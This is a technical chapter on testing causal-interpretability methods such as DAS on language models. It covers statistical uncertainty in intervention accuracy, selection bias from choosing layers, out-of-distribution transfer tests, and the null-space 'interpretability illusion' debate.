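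Some pairs require no change in the output, so a swap that does nothing gets them right. When the swap targets the position of the correct option, these are the pairs where only the letters change, which make up a third of the total if the three kinds of pair count equally. The addition task mixes random sources with sources chosen to flip the carry digit. About half of the random sources have the same carry digit as the base, so doing nothing scores about 25%. On the city prompts, half of the base prompts are about an attribute other than the one being swapped, so doing nothing scores about 50%.

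| Variable in Llama-3.1-8B | Swap with no effect | Whole-state patching | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the option | 33% | 46% | 77% |
| Carry digit | 25% | 35% | 54% |
| Country of a city | 50% | 47% | 58% |

The last two columns are averages over layers. DAS scores about the same on the carry digit and the country, but its score is 29 points above that of an ineffective swap for the carry digit and only 8 points above for the country.

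The carry result has a different weakness. One base in the benchmark is 27 + 64 = 91, and a source that flips its carry digit is 21 + 60 = 81. Removing the carry from the base should give 81, but a feature that holds the finished tens digit would also pass, because 81 is the source's own answer. With the random source 42 + 29 = 71, which also has a carry, the output should remain 91, while the tens-digit feature would give 71. In Llama, DAS seemed to find the carry digit in the middle layers with the first kind of source, but Mueller and colleagues report that it failed completely with random sources. A held-out test that used only carry-flipping sources would not have revealed this failure, however carefully the data had been split.

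### How uncertain a score is

If a method gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test examples right, the 95% *Wilson interval* for its true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96,$$

where $n$ counts all the test examples, right and wrong. For 48 successes out of 50, this gives about 87–99%. The more familiar calculation, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 91–101%, which includes impossible values.

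The usual standard error is even less useful for a perfect score, because it is zero. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 starts at 93%. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leaks between training and test data, reports the same bound for simulations in which all 50 runs gave a positive result. Several methods score 100% at their best layer on the colour task. With only 26 pairs left after filtering, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate as low as 87%.

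Confidence intervals also show when a test set may be too small to compare two results. In the carry-digit search described earlier, the two versions of the model got 1 and 8 of 64 held-out pairs right. The intervals, about 0–8% and 6–23%, overlap, so we can't be confident from them alone that the versions differ.

The formula assumes independent examples. Three pairs made from the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so 150 pairs from 50 questions provide less information than 150 independent pairs. If the correlation within a question is 0.5, they are equivalent to 75 independent pairs. A simple solution is to bootstrap whole questions, keeping all of each question's pairs together, then compute IIA on thousands of these draws and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The post-training study did this for its accuracy comparisons, drawing whole problems 10,000 times.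 Bootstrapping can't be used for a perfect score, because every draw would also be perfect.

### The best of many layers

Suppose 32 layers all have a true IIA of 50%, and we score each on 50 examples. Each score has a standard error of 7.1 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will be about 65%, although that layer is no better than the others.

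The layers normally share the same test questions, so their errors are correlated. If one layer gets an unusually easy set of questions, so do the others, and this shared luck doesn't help any of them to stand out. With correlation $\rho$ between the errors of any two layers, the expected score of the best of $m$ is roughly

$$p+c_m\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true IIA and $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. For a true IIA of 50%, selection adds this many points:

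| Settings tried | 50 examples, independent | 50 examples, $\rho=0.5$ | 50 examples, $\rho=0.9$ | 1,000 examples, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 18 | 13 | 6 | 4 |

Selecting the best layer inflates the reported score less when true scores are high, because no score can exceed 100%. If all 32 layers had a true IIA of 90% and their errors were independent, the highest measured IIA would average 97.6%.

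Mueller and colleagues list the best layer beside the mean over layers. For the position of the correct option in Gemma-2, DAS averages 77% on the colour task and reaches 93% at the best layer. Luck could account for several points of the 93%, but probably not for most of the 16-point gap. On the science questions, where the test set is more than 20 times larger, picking the best layer by luck could add only about two points, but the best layer is still 12 points above the mean. The layers evidently differ, as we would expect, because a network can't store the position of the answer before computing it.

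The mean also involves some selection. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues report the highest score among a few token positions they picked by hand, and they don't specify which split they used to choose the position. Taking the higher score from two equally good positions, each with a true IIA of 50%, would inflate the result by about four points on average with 50 independent examples. The mean also includes layers where nobody would expect to find the variable, so it measures something different from the score at a chosen layer.

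The solution is to choose the layer by its validation score and report its test score. In the example with 32 equally good layers, the chosen layer would score about 65% on the validation set and 50% on the test set, because its advantage on the validation questions was due to chance and would not carry over to new ones.

### What to report

A reader can judge most of these problems from a few numbers:

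- IIA on the training, validation and test sets, and the gap between training and test. All three should come from the final version, after any rounding of the mask.
- The number of items and pairs in each set, before and after filtering.
- An interval for the test score, calculated by item.
- The number of settings tried, including layers, token positions and hypotheses, and the split that decided between them.
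- The test score of every seed at the chosen setting. With three seeds, showing all three is more informative than showing the best.
- The scores of whole-state patching and of a swap with no effect on the same pairs.

Publishing the result for each question helps readers compare two methods, because overall scores don't show which questions each method got right. Suppose one method gets eight more questions right than another on a test set of 50. If there are eight questions that only the first method gets right and none that only the second gets right, an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions where the methods disagree, gives $p=0.008$. If those counts are 12 and four, the same lead gives $p=0.08$.

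### Working with about 100 examples

With 100 questions, a single split wastes data. If 20 questions form the test set and the method gets 18 right, the interval is 70–97%. *Nested cross-validation* uses every question for testing without letting it influence the featurizer that it tests:

1. Divide the questions into five groups of 20, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 80 into four groups of 20. For every setting, train on three of these groups and score on the fourth, rotating until each has served once.
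3. Take the setting with the best average, train it on all 80 questions, and score it on the 20 set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the five groups set aside in turn, and combine the results.

All 100 questions now have a held-out result. If 90% are correct, the interval is roughly 83–94%; it is not exact because the five training sets overlap. Trying 32 layers and three widths would take 1,925 fits, which is feasible if each needs only about 40 updates, as in Mueller and colleagues' colour task. The combined score describes the whole procedure rather than any single featurizer. If the five rounds choose very different layers, there is too little data to locate the variable.

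Generating more data is better where the task allows it. The colour task draws its wrong options from a set of 11 colours, so varying the wrong options and their order could produce 2,880 questions from one object with its usual colour. These would all have to stay in the same split and wouldn't add any new objects. Since each question states the answer, researchers could also invent facts, such as yellow salmon. But Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers only 72% of questions with a changed colour, compared with 92% of the originals, so the filter would remove more of the invented questions. The model may also not answer the rest in the same way as ordinary ones.

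If neither option is practical, a researcher can fit less by taking the layer and token position from earlier work on other data, fixing a small number of directions in advance, and using all the available questions for one fit and one test. This might miss a better location, but because only one setting is tried, the score doesn't need to be corrected for picking the best of many.

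## Testing on inputs drawn from a different distribution

A random split puts examples of the same kind into the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset for the two-friends task has 10,000 training sentences, each with two names from a list of 100. Every name appears in about 200 training sentences, so the test sentences contain only names that also appear in training. A featurizer that has learned something separate about each name will therefore pass the held-out test.

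A larger test set from the training distribution won't expose a featurizer that relies on a shortcut. If the shortcut disagrees with the causal variable on 1% of inputs, the featurizer loses about one point of IIA, whether the test set has 50 examples or 50,000. The tester has to construct inputs on which the shortcut and the variable often disagree.

### Why training can favour a quirk

Gradient descent can prefer a direction that includes a shortcut over one that contains only the variable. Take a hidden vector with two entries. The first holds the variable, and the output depends on it alone. The second is a quirk that the network ignores, but in the training data it always changes along with the variable, by $c$ times as much. If the variable differs by $v$ between source and base, then $\Delta=(v,cv)$. Under the linear approximation we used for rotations, swapping along $u=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$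 changes the output by

$$\delta y\approx\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta+c\sin\theta)\,v.$$

At $\theta=0$ the direction contains only the variable, and the effect is $v$. But for $c=1$ the effect is largest at 22.5 degrees, where it is $1.21v$. The loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training tilts the direction towards the quirk. This table gives the effects as multiples of $v$:

| Size of the quirk in training | Angle with the largest effect | Training pairs | New pairs, quirk constant | New pairs, quirk reversed |
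|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the variable | 22.5° | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Three times the variable | 36° | 2.08 | 0.66 | −0.76 |

Removing the quirk from the test inputs may therefore lower IIA only slightly, because most of the effect remains. Reversing the quirk is a harder test, and in the bottom row it pushes the output the wrong way. The example also shows that a failed test doesn't prove the network lacks the variable, since both tilted directions are still closer to the variable than to the quirk.

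### New names and entities

In their main language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues used no sentence in both the training and evaluation sets, but names could appear in both. They then repeated the experiment with no names shared between the two sets. They intervened at layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with half of the hidden vector assigned to the order of the names. They compared the trained model with a randomly initialised one, and a reversible featurizer with a linear one.

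They plot the IIA values and describe the results in words:

| Model | Featurizer | Overlapping names | Separate names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reversible | Perfect | No match found |
| Trained | Reversible | Perfect | Perfect |
| Trained | Linear | Near perfect | Reasonably high |

In their main discussion, Sutter and colleagues mention only that the featurizer fails on new names. The appendix shows that it fails on the random model but succeeds on the trained one. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a network that can do the task from one that can't, which a held-out test could not do.

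A likely explanation is that a random network doesn't compare the names, so the featurizer has to. Each name enters the network as an arbitrary vector, and the featurizer must learn to recognise the names one by one. The trained network already computes the order of the names, and apparently represents it in much the same way for every pair.

Poor training could also explain a failure like this. The featurizers were trained for two passes through a million interventions, or about 7,800 steps. On a random 31-million-parameter model with overlapping names, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. If training on separate names stopped before such a drop, the training score would be low too, and the failure would not be evidence about names. A high training score would rule this out. In a check on five other versions of the trained 410-million-parameter model,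 the reversible featurizer did badly on one that had learned the task, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the featurizer's training.

The test also leaves two of their more worrying results unexplained. It covers only the 410-million-parameter model, so we don't know whether the matches to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, would hold with different names. The reversible featurizer also still beats the linear one on the trained model. This may be because the network encodes the order partly in a nonlinear way, or because the featurizer adds a computation that works for any name.

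New names can also cause trouble simply because of how they are tokenized. If an unfamiliar name takes two tokens where the old ones took one, the variable may end up at a different token. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by using only names that are a single token in every model they test. Their private test set for the two-friends task has names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set. Because the names and objects change together, we couldn't tell from a low score which of them was responsible.

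### RAVEL: separating new entities from new templates

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for testing the two changes separately. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The city portion, for example, has 3,552 cities, six attributes such as country, continent and language, and 150 prompt templates.

The *entity split* puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the validation and test sets, with the same templates in all three sets. The *context split* divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions, with the same entities in all three sets.

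They also require each feature to leave other attributes alone. Take "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source. Swapping the continent feature should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. For an attribute $A$, they compute

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\mathrm{Iso}(A)\big].$$

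As in the HyperDAS results, Cause is how often a swap makes the intended change, and Iso is how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged. A swap with no effect still averages about 50% across the two, so the average is hard to interpret without the separate Cause and Iso scores.

These are the Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over all five entity types. The multi-task versions of DBM and DAS train for both goals, while the ordinary versions train only for Cause.

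| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DBM | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Whole-state patching involves no learning, so its scores suggest that the two test sets are about equally hard. Multi-task DAS does 5.5 points worse on new entities than on new templates, while ordinary DAS does only 0.8 points worse. Multi-task DAS trains for isolation as well as change, which improves on ordinary DAS by 8.3 points on new templates but by only 3.6 on new entities, so more than half of the gain seems to depend on having seen the entities before. Huang and colleagues report the score from whichever of 32 layers did best on the test set, which may raise all of these scores a little.

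The entity split is most informative in the early layers, where the features that multi-task DAS finds fail on unseen entities. For a city's country, Cause becomes relatively high at layer 8, and Iso rises from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16. In the early layers, the hidden vector probably identifies the city but contains little about its country. DAS can still learn which country goes with each training city, but that doesn't help with new cities.

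A low Iso score can also occur because the network itself doesn't separate two attributes. Latitude and longitude were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were country and language. If methods with different training objectives fail on the same pairs of attributes, the cause is more likely to be the network than any one featurizer.

Neither split changes entities and templates together. A tester could do so by dividing each into old and new sets and scoring all four combinations. Old entities in old templates, with sentences that were not in training, give the ordinary held-out score. Comparing the other three scores with this one would show how much each change lowers the score, and whether the drop from changing both equals the sum of the separate drops.

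### New templates

If a featurizer fails on a new template, it may have overfitted to the wording or layout of the old one, or the swap may be happening at the wrong token because the new layout moved the tokens. The last token of the prompt is easy to find in any template, but "the token after the city's name" may be a verb in one template and a comma in another.

Sun and colleagues found an extreme case with HyperDAS, which selects the tokens where it intervenes. Some RAVEL prompts are in JSON, a data format that uses braces and quotation marks. At layer 29 of Llama3-8B, HyperDAS often made the swap at these punctuation tokens, which no one had previously known to store attributes. A featurizer fitted to these tokens could not run on an ordinary sentence, which has no matching tokens. At layer 15, HyperDAS mostly selected the entity's name, which every template contains.

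For the arithmetic task, Mueller and colleagues use six templates for each pair of numbers. Training on five and testing on the sixth, with new sums, would test whether a carry feature depends on the phrasing. Leaving out each template in turn would also show whether one unusual template causes most of the failures.

### New contrasts between base and source

The sources in the training pairs determine what a featurizer has to distinguish. Mueller and colleagues give an example from the two-friends task. If the source replaces one of the names with a random name, training selects for whatever makes the network prefer the right friend to a random person, rather than for whatever makes it choose between the two friends.

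Failure on a new contrast usually means that two variables always changed together in the training pairs and the featurizer learned the wrong one. This is probably why DAS seemed to find the carry digit in Llama when the sources flipped the carry but failed with random sources. A new contrast can also be an unfair test, because the algorithm may make no prediction for it. For example, if the source has five answer options and the base has four, the source may supply a position that doesn't exist in the base.

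The score of a swap with no effect also changes with the contrast, so a tester should recalculate that baseline for each kind of pair.

### New contexts, numbers and answer words

In their 2023 study of Alpaca, Wu and colleagues ran several transfer tests on the task of determining whether a price lies between two limits. They trained their main featurizers on prompts with many different limits. For one test, they trained a new featurizer only on prompts with the limits $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it on prompts with the limits $2.51 and $5.51.

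Changing the limits can distinguish a feature for "above the lower limit" from one for "above $5.49". Suppose the base price is $1.00 and the source price is $4.00, and both inputs use the new lower limit of $2.51. The source price is above that limit, so the algorithm predicts that the swap changes the answer to yes. A feature that compared the price with $5.49 would carry over a "no" from the source, and the swap would not change the answer.

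They also put irrelevant text in front of the instructions, using 20 passages generated with GPT-4, and replaced the answers "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False". They measured IIA on the new prompts at each layer and token position they tried. The last column below gives the correlation between these scores and those from the main experiment, so a high value means the featurizers work at the same layers and token positions.

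| Test prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, both limits | 85% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Limits used in training ($5.49–$8.49) | 94% | 94% | 0.97 |
| New limits ($2.51–$5.51) | 95% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant text in front | 84% | 83% | 0.99 |
| True/False instead of Yes/No | 84% | 83% | 0.87 |

The highest IIA barely changes in any of the tests. But each maximum may come from a different layer and token, so it could hide a failure at a particular location. With "True" and "False", IIA fell at the last token in the top three layers, and leaving out those locations raised the correlation to 0.92. Wu and colleagues think that the network has by then combined the variable with the word it is about to output. A feature at that location would partly represent "Yes", and tests on the original prompts could not have shown this.

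They ran the same checks on a randomly initialised model. The best featurizer there reached 69% IIA on the original task and 0% on every transfer test. This is weaker evidence for transfer tests than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would have scored 66% on the original task, so hardly anyone would have trusted the featurizer even without the transfer tests. The random Pythia model is a better demonstration, since its featurizer had a perfect held-out score with overlapping names.

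### A new task that should use the same variable

If a network has a general feature for the position of the correct option, a featurizer trained to find it on colour questions should also work on science questions. Passing this test would be strong evidence for such a feature, because the science questions share few of the colour questions' quirks.

Failure on a new task is harder to interpret than failure under any other shift, because the network may answer many of the new questions wrongly or may store the same variable in different directions for each task. Feucht and colleagues found overlap between the subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and sums, which suggests that the tasks share some directions, but overlap is an indirect measure. A transfer test would swap activations along the month directions in the weekday task and measure whether the answers change as predicted.

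Transfer scores are easier to compare across tasks if we express them as a share of what a new fit would achieve:

$$T=\frac{\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{transfer}}-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{no effect}}}{\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{new fit}}-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{no effect}}}.$$

For the position variable in Gemma-2, DAS trained on science questions reached 88% at its best layer. If a swap with no effect scores 33% on the same pairs, a colour featurizer that scores 75% would have $T=(75-33)/(88-33)=0.76$. The ratio is unreliable when the new fit scores only slightly above the baseline, because the denominator is close to zero.

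### Working out why a test failed

The network may use a different mechanism on the new inputs, a possibility Geiger, Harding and Icard also raise. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* that changes in distribution typically reroute the computation in image classifiers. Their measure of how well circuits hold up across picture styles had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new styles.

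A few extra measurements on the new inputs can narrow down the explanation:

| Result on the new inputs | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The network often answers wrongly without a swap | It can't do the new task reliably | Keep only correct answers, or choose an easier shift |
| Whole-state patching has stopped working at this location | The variable is at another layer or token | Search for the new location on validation data |
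| Whole-state patching works, but a new DAS fit doesn't | The network may encode the variable nonlinearly there, or training failed | Check the training score |
| A new fit works, but the old one doesn't | The old fit was narrow, or the network uses different directions | Fit both kinds of input together |

The last row is the most difficult to interpret, but the number of directions the fit needs can help. A linear encoding of a variable with four possible values needs at most three directions, because the differences between four points span at most three dimensions. Suppose three directions are enough for each task separately. If three are also enough for both tasks together, the network probably has a shared feature and the old fit had mixed in a quirk. If the joint fit needs six, the network probably stores the variable separately for each task. This test doesn't work if the fit is allowed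 many more directions, such as 16, because two separate features would easily fit into them.

Filtering out prompts that the model answers incorrectly is sensible, but it can hide useful information. Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly. The highest IIA was still 71%, and scores across locations had a correlation of 0.84 with the original scores. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. To learn why a network fails, a tester would need to keep such prompts and analyse them separately.

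### When a simplified model generalises differently

The same problem arises when researchers replace part of a network with something simpler. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on controlled datasets, including a code-completion task and the Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. They simplified the models' internal representations, for instance by reducing the number of dimensions or clustering similar states. They then compared the simplified and original models on ordinary test inputs and on inputs that required systematic generalisation, meaning that the model had to apply the task's rules to inputs designed to differ from the training data.

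The simplified models matched the originals more closely on ordinary inputs than on unusual ones. In some cases the original generalised and the simplified model failed. This may be because the simplification removes directions that vary little on ordinary inputs, even though the network needs them for unusual ones.

In other cases, the simplified model generalised better than the original. This is also a failure, because the simplified model was meant to describe the original, including its mistakes. Friedman and colleagues detected this by comparing the two models. Task accuracy alone would have made the simplified model look like an improvement. The certified image circuits of Anani and colleagues had the same problem on difficult photographs.

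IIA can fail to reveal this kind of mismatch, because a featurizer that corrects the network's mistakes raises the score. It is therefore important to report the network's own accuracy alongside IIA on new inputs, as Wu and colleagues did.

### How general a claim should be

Huang and colleagues include generalisation among their four requirements for an interpretability method, meaning that the effects the method identifies should carry over to similar inputs that the network gets right. Sutter and colleagues go further and argue that generalisation should have a crucial role in causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. The reason is that their theorem guarantees a perfect featurizer, but not that it works on new inputs.

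Neither requirement specifies how different the new inputs have to be, and a tester can always find a shift that breaks a featurizer. The practical solution is to state the range of inputs in the claim. The claim that Gemma-2 stores the position of the correct option needs evidence from several kinds of question, but much less evidence is needed if the claim covers only four-option colour questions.

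### A worked test plan

Suppose a researcher claims that 16 directions at the last token of one layer of Gemma-2 2B hold the position of the correct option. She trains DAS on colour questions with two kinds of source. One kind moves the answer and keeps the letters, and the other changes the letters and keeps the position. She chooses the layer on validation data, freezes the directions, and writes down these predictions before running any of the tests:

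| Test | Prediction | If it fails, check |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, plus three colours absent from training | IIA of at least 85% | Gemma's accuracy without a swap |
| Sources that move the answer and change the letters | IIA of at least 85%, with the source's own letter on fewer than 5% of pairs | Which wrong answers are common |
| Unrelated paragraph before each question | IIA of at least 85% | Gemma's accuracy without a swap |
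| Options printed before the question | IIA of at least 75% | Whole-state patching at other layers and tokens |
| School science questions | $T$ of at least 0.7 | A new fit, then a joint fit |
| Base questions with no options | Answer unchanged on at least 95% of pairs | Whether swapping 16 random directions also changes the answer |

The thresholds are judgements, but fixing them in advance prevents her from deciding afterwards that 60% was good enough. She sets a lower threshold for the reordered options because Gemma may have to compute the answer differently when they come before the question.

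For the test that changes both position and letters, she also records what would happen under a rival hypothesis, that the directions hold the letter. In that case, most failures should give the source's own letter, such as F on the salmon pair. A random mixture of wrong letters would instead suggest damage from the swap.

The test on questions without answer options checks that the swap has no effect when there is no position to change. If the base is "What colour is salmon?", importing a position from a multiple-choice question should leave the answer as pink. A different answer would mean the directions carry more than the position, or the swap has moved the hidden vector into a state the network can't use.

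She plans for about 200 pairs per test after filtering. At that size, a score of 85% has a 95% interval of 79–89%, while with 50 pairs, a score of 86% has an interval of 74–93%. Gemma correctly answers 74% of the sources in which both the position and the letters change, so she needs about 270 questions for that test to have 200 left. She uses the easier science questions because Gemma gets 79% of them right, compared with 59% of the harder ones. She also reports how many questions the filter removes.

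Suppose every prediction holds except the one for science questions, where the featurizer scores 50%. A swap with no effect would score 33% and a new fit scores 88%, so $T$ is only $(50 - 33)/(88 - 33) = 0.31$. She then finds that three directions are the fewest that work on each task. If three also work for both tasks together, she can propose those as a shared feature. She will need a third kind of question to test them, because the science questions are now part of the training data. If the joint fit needs six, she should limit her claim to colour questions.

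## Gerrymandered features that pass held-out tests

A gerrymandered feature can pass held-out and cross-distribution tests even though the network doesn't use it as a unit. The name comes from electoral districts that politicians draw around chosen voters to get the result they want.

### Rocks, walls and circuits

Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone trained a featurizer, in what they call *triviality arguments*. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states makes its transitions match the program's. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, $s_1$ to $s_4$, while a program alternates between A and B. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock counts as running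 the program. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that by this standard the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the right structure.

The mapping for the rock covers only what happened, and tells us nothing about what the rock would have done from a different state. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues therefore require a mapping to hold under interventions too. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the physical system and $\mathcal{H}$ the program, let $i$ be an intervention on the system and $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the program, and let $\tau$ translate the system's values into the program's. The requirement is

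$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Intervening on the system and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the program. Interchange interventions test whether this holds for a neural network.

The equation still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing $\tau$. Geiger and colleagues note that any one-to-one recoding of a system's variables satisfies it, as long as we also recode the interventions. They give an example with two circuits that take four inputs, $a_1$ to $a_4$, each 0 or 1. The first circuit computes $B_1$, which is 1 if $a_1=a_2$, and $B_2$, which is 1 if $a_3=a_4$, then outputs 1 if $B_1=B_2$. The second circuit also computes whether $a_1=a_2$ and stores the result in $D_1$. But it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, stores it in $D_2$, and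 outputs a copy of $D_2$.

No single part of the second circuit holds the value of $B_2$, but we can recover it because $a_3=a_4$ exactly when $D_1=D_2$. A recoding therefore turns the second circuit into the first. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, for instance, $D_1=1$ and $D_2=0$, which translates to $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$ and an output of 0. Under the algorithm, setting $B_1$ to 0 and holding $B_2$ fixed should change the output to 1. To make this intervention on the second circuit, we have to change both $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the output does become 1. But changing only $D_2$ would have had the same effect, and changing only $D_1$ would have had none. The recoded intervention works because it sets $D_2$, which the output copies, to the desired answer.

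Whether this recoding is legitimate depends on which operations we accept as interventions on one variable. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that such questions are best explored through generalisation and prediction. This criterion excludes the rock, because we have to decide whether each new state counts as A or B after the rock enters it, so the mapping never predicts anything. The same objection applies to the lookup table in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which can match any network to any algorithm.

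Held-out tests can't rule out the recoded circuit, because the recoding is correct for all 16 possible inputs. To reject it, we would have to add a requirement, such as that each variable correspond to a natural part of the system rather than a relation between parts. This requirement matches how an engineer would describe the circuit, but it's hard to state precisely. Both sets of variables are equally good mathematical descriptions of the circuit, and in a neural network it is less obvious what the parts are.

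### A direction that borrows its effect

Learned directions can exploit the same freedom. In the toy network described earlier, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, an input $x$ produces the hidden vector $(x,0,x)$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is the disconnected one and the second is the dormant one. With a base of 1 and a source of 3, different swaps have these results:

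| What the swap copies from the source | Hidden vector afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The first unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first and second units | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The direction in the last row lies within the first two units, yet copying both units in full does not change the output. The two hidden vectors differ by $(2,0,2)$, which has a component of $\sqrt2$ along the direction, so the swap moves the base by $(1,1,0)$. This puts half of the first unit's difference into the second unit, where the output weight of 2 produces the full effect.

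If the direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected unit, such a swap transfers a share $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ of the difference to the dormant unit. This share is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. Makelov and colleagues prove that the strongest directions of this type are therefore equal mixtures of the two parts.

Transformers have a similar arrangement. Each feed-forward block adds its output to the hidden vector, but the vector also passes around the block unchanged. In the toy network, the first two units correspond to the block and the third to the route around it.

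### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the two-friends task (also called indirect object identification). Earlier work had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name. Heads in later layers read this signal and pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 is between these two groups but had not appeared to contribute much.

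They used DAS to find one direction in the block's 3,072 internal activations that would carry the position. The block's output has only 768 entries, so its output matrix has a *null space* of at least 2,304 dimensions, along which the activations can vary without affecting anything later. They also fitted a direction in the hidden vector after layer 8, through which all the information at that token has to pass.

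They measured the *logit difference*, the network's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. The table shows what share of this difference each swap removes, and how often the swap makes the network prefer the other name. A share above 100% means the swap reverses the preference on average. For the hidden vector, "without its null-space part" means keeping only the part that the three main name-picking heads can read.

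| What the swap copies | Logit difference removed | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

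Copying the whole block makes the network slightly more confident in the correct name, but copying one direction within it removes almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappears without the direction's null-space part, even though that part has no effect by itself. For the direction in the hidden vector, removing the null-space part changes little, as we would hope. Even 4.2% matters, because several heads carry the position and a single component rarely reverses the preference alone.

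A held-out test would not have revealed the problem. Makelov and colleagues split 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places evenly between training and testing, and tested on a sentence template that did not occur in training. They trained on several hundred pairs and found essentially the same results with more. Allowing 100 directions in the block instead of one raised the share removed to 62%, but it fell to 17% when they removed the directions' null-space parts.

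In the most telling check, they gave the block random weights, fitted a direction to the random block's activations, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had. So the search succeeds because of the block's position in the network, and its success is not evidence about what the block has learned.

The same problem can affect conclusions about where a network stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, though copying the whole feed-forward block had almost no effect. They also showed that in many middle layers, ROME, which edits a fact by slightly changing a block's output weights, is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. This may explain the earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that don't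 appear to store the fact.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that there is nothing inherently wrong with a direction that lies partly in a null space, because the directions that earlier layers write to need not be perpendicular to the ones that later layers ignore.

The toy network supports this objection. Its first layer writes every input along $(1,0,1)$, so this direction is the best description of how the network stores $x$. Half of its squared length lies in the first unit, which has no connection to the output, so a rule that rejected every direction with a large null-space part would reject the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues used a more specific test of whether the effect survives without that part. For $(1,0,1)$ it does, because removing the first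 unit leaves the third.

But the result also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we rotate the hidden layer's axes so that one is the suspicious direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The activation along this axis then varies with the input and affects the output. Of the other two axes, one is disconnected, meaning it varies without affecting the output, and the other is dormant. The third unit, which seemed to be the real carrier, is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes.

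In the toy network, removing the whole null space doesn't help the test tell the suspicious direction from the third unit. The output is a single number, so it doesn't depend on any direction perpendicular to $(0,2,1)$, not only the first unit. If we remove all of these, the suspicious direction and the third unit both reduce to $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and swapping along it gives the full effect. In GPT-2, removing the null space still leaves 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions.

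Makelov and colleagues respond that real networks have components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, that appear to do different jobs. To make the suspicious direction look natural in GPT-2, we would have to define new variables that mix the feed-forward block's activations with the hidden vector that passes around it, and this would be a worse explanation.

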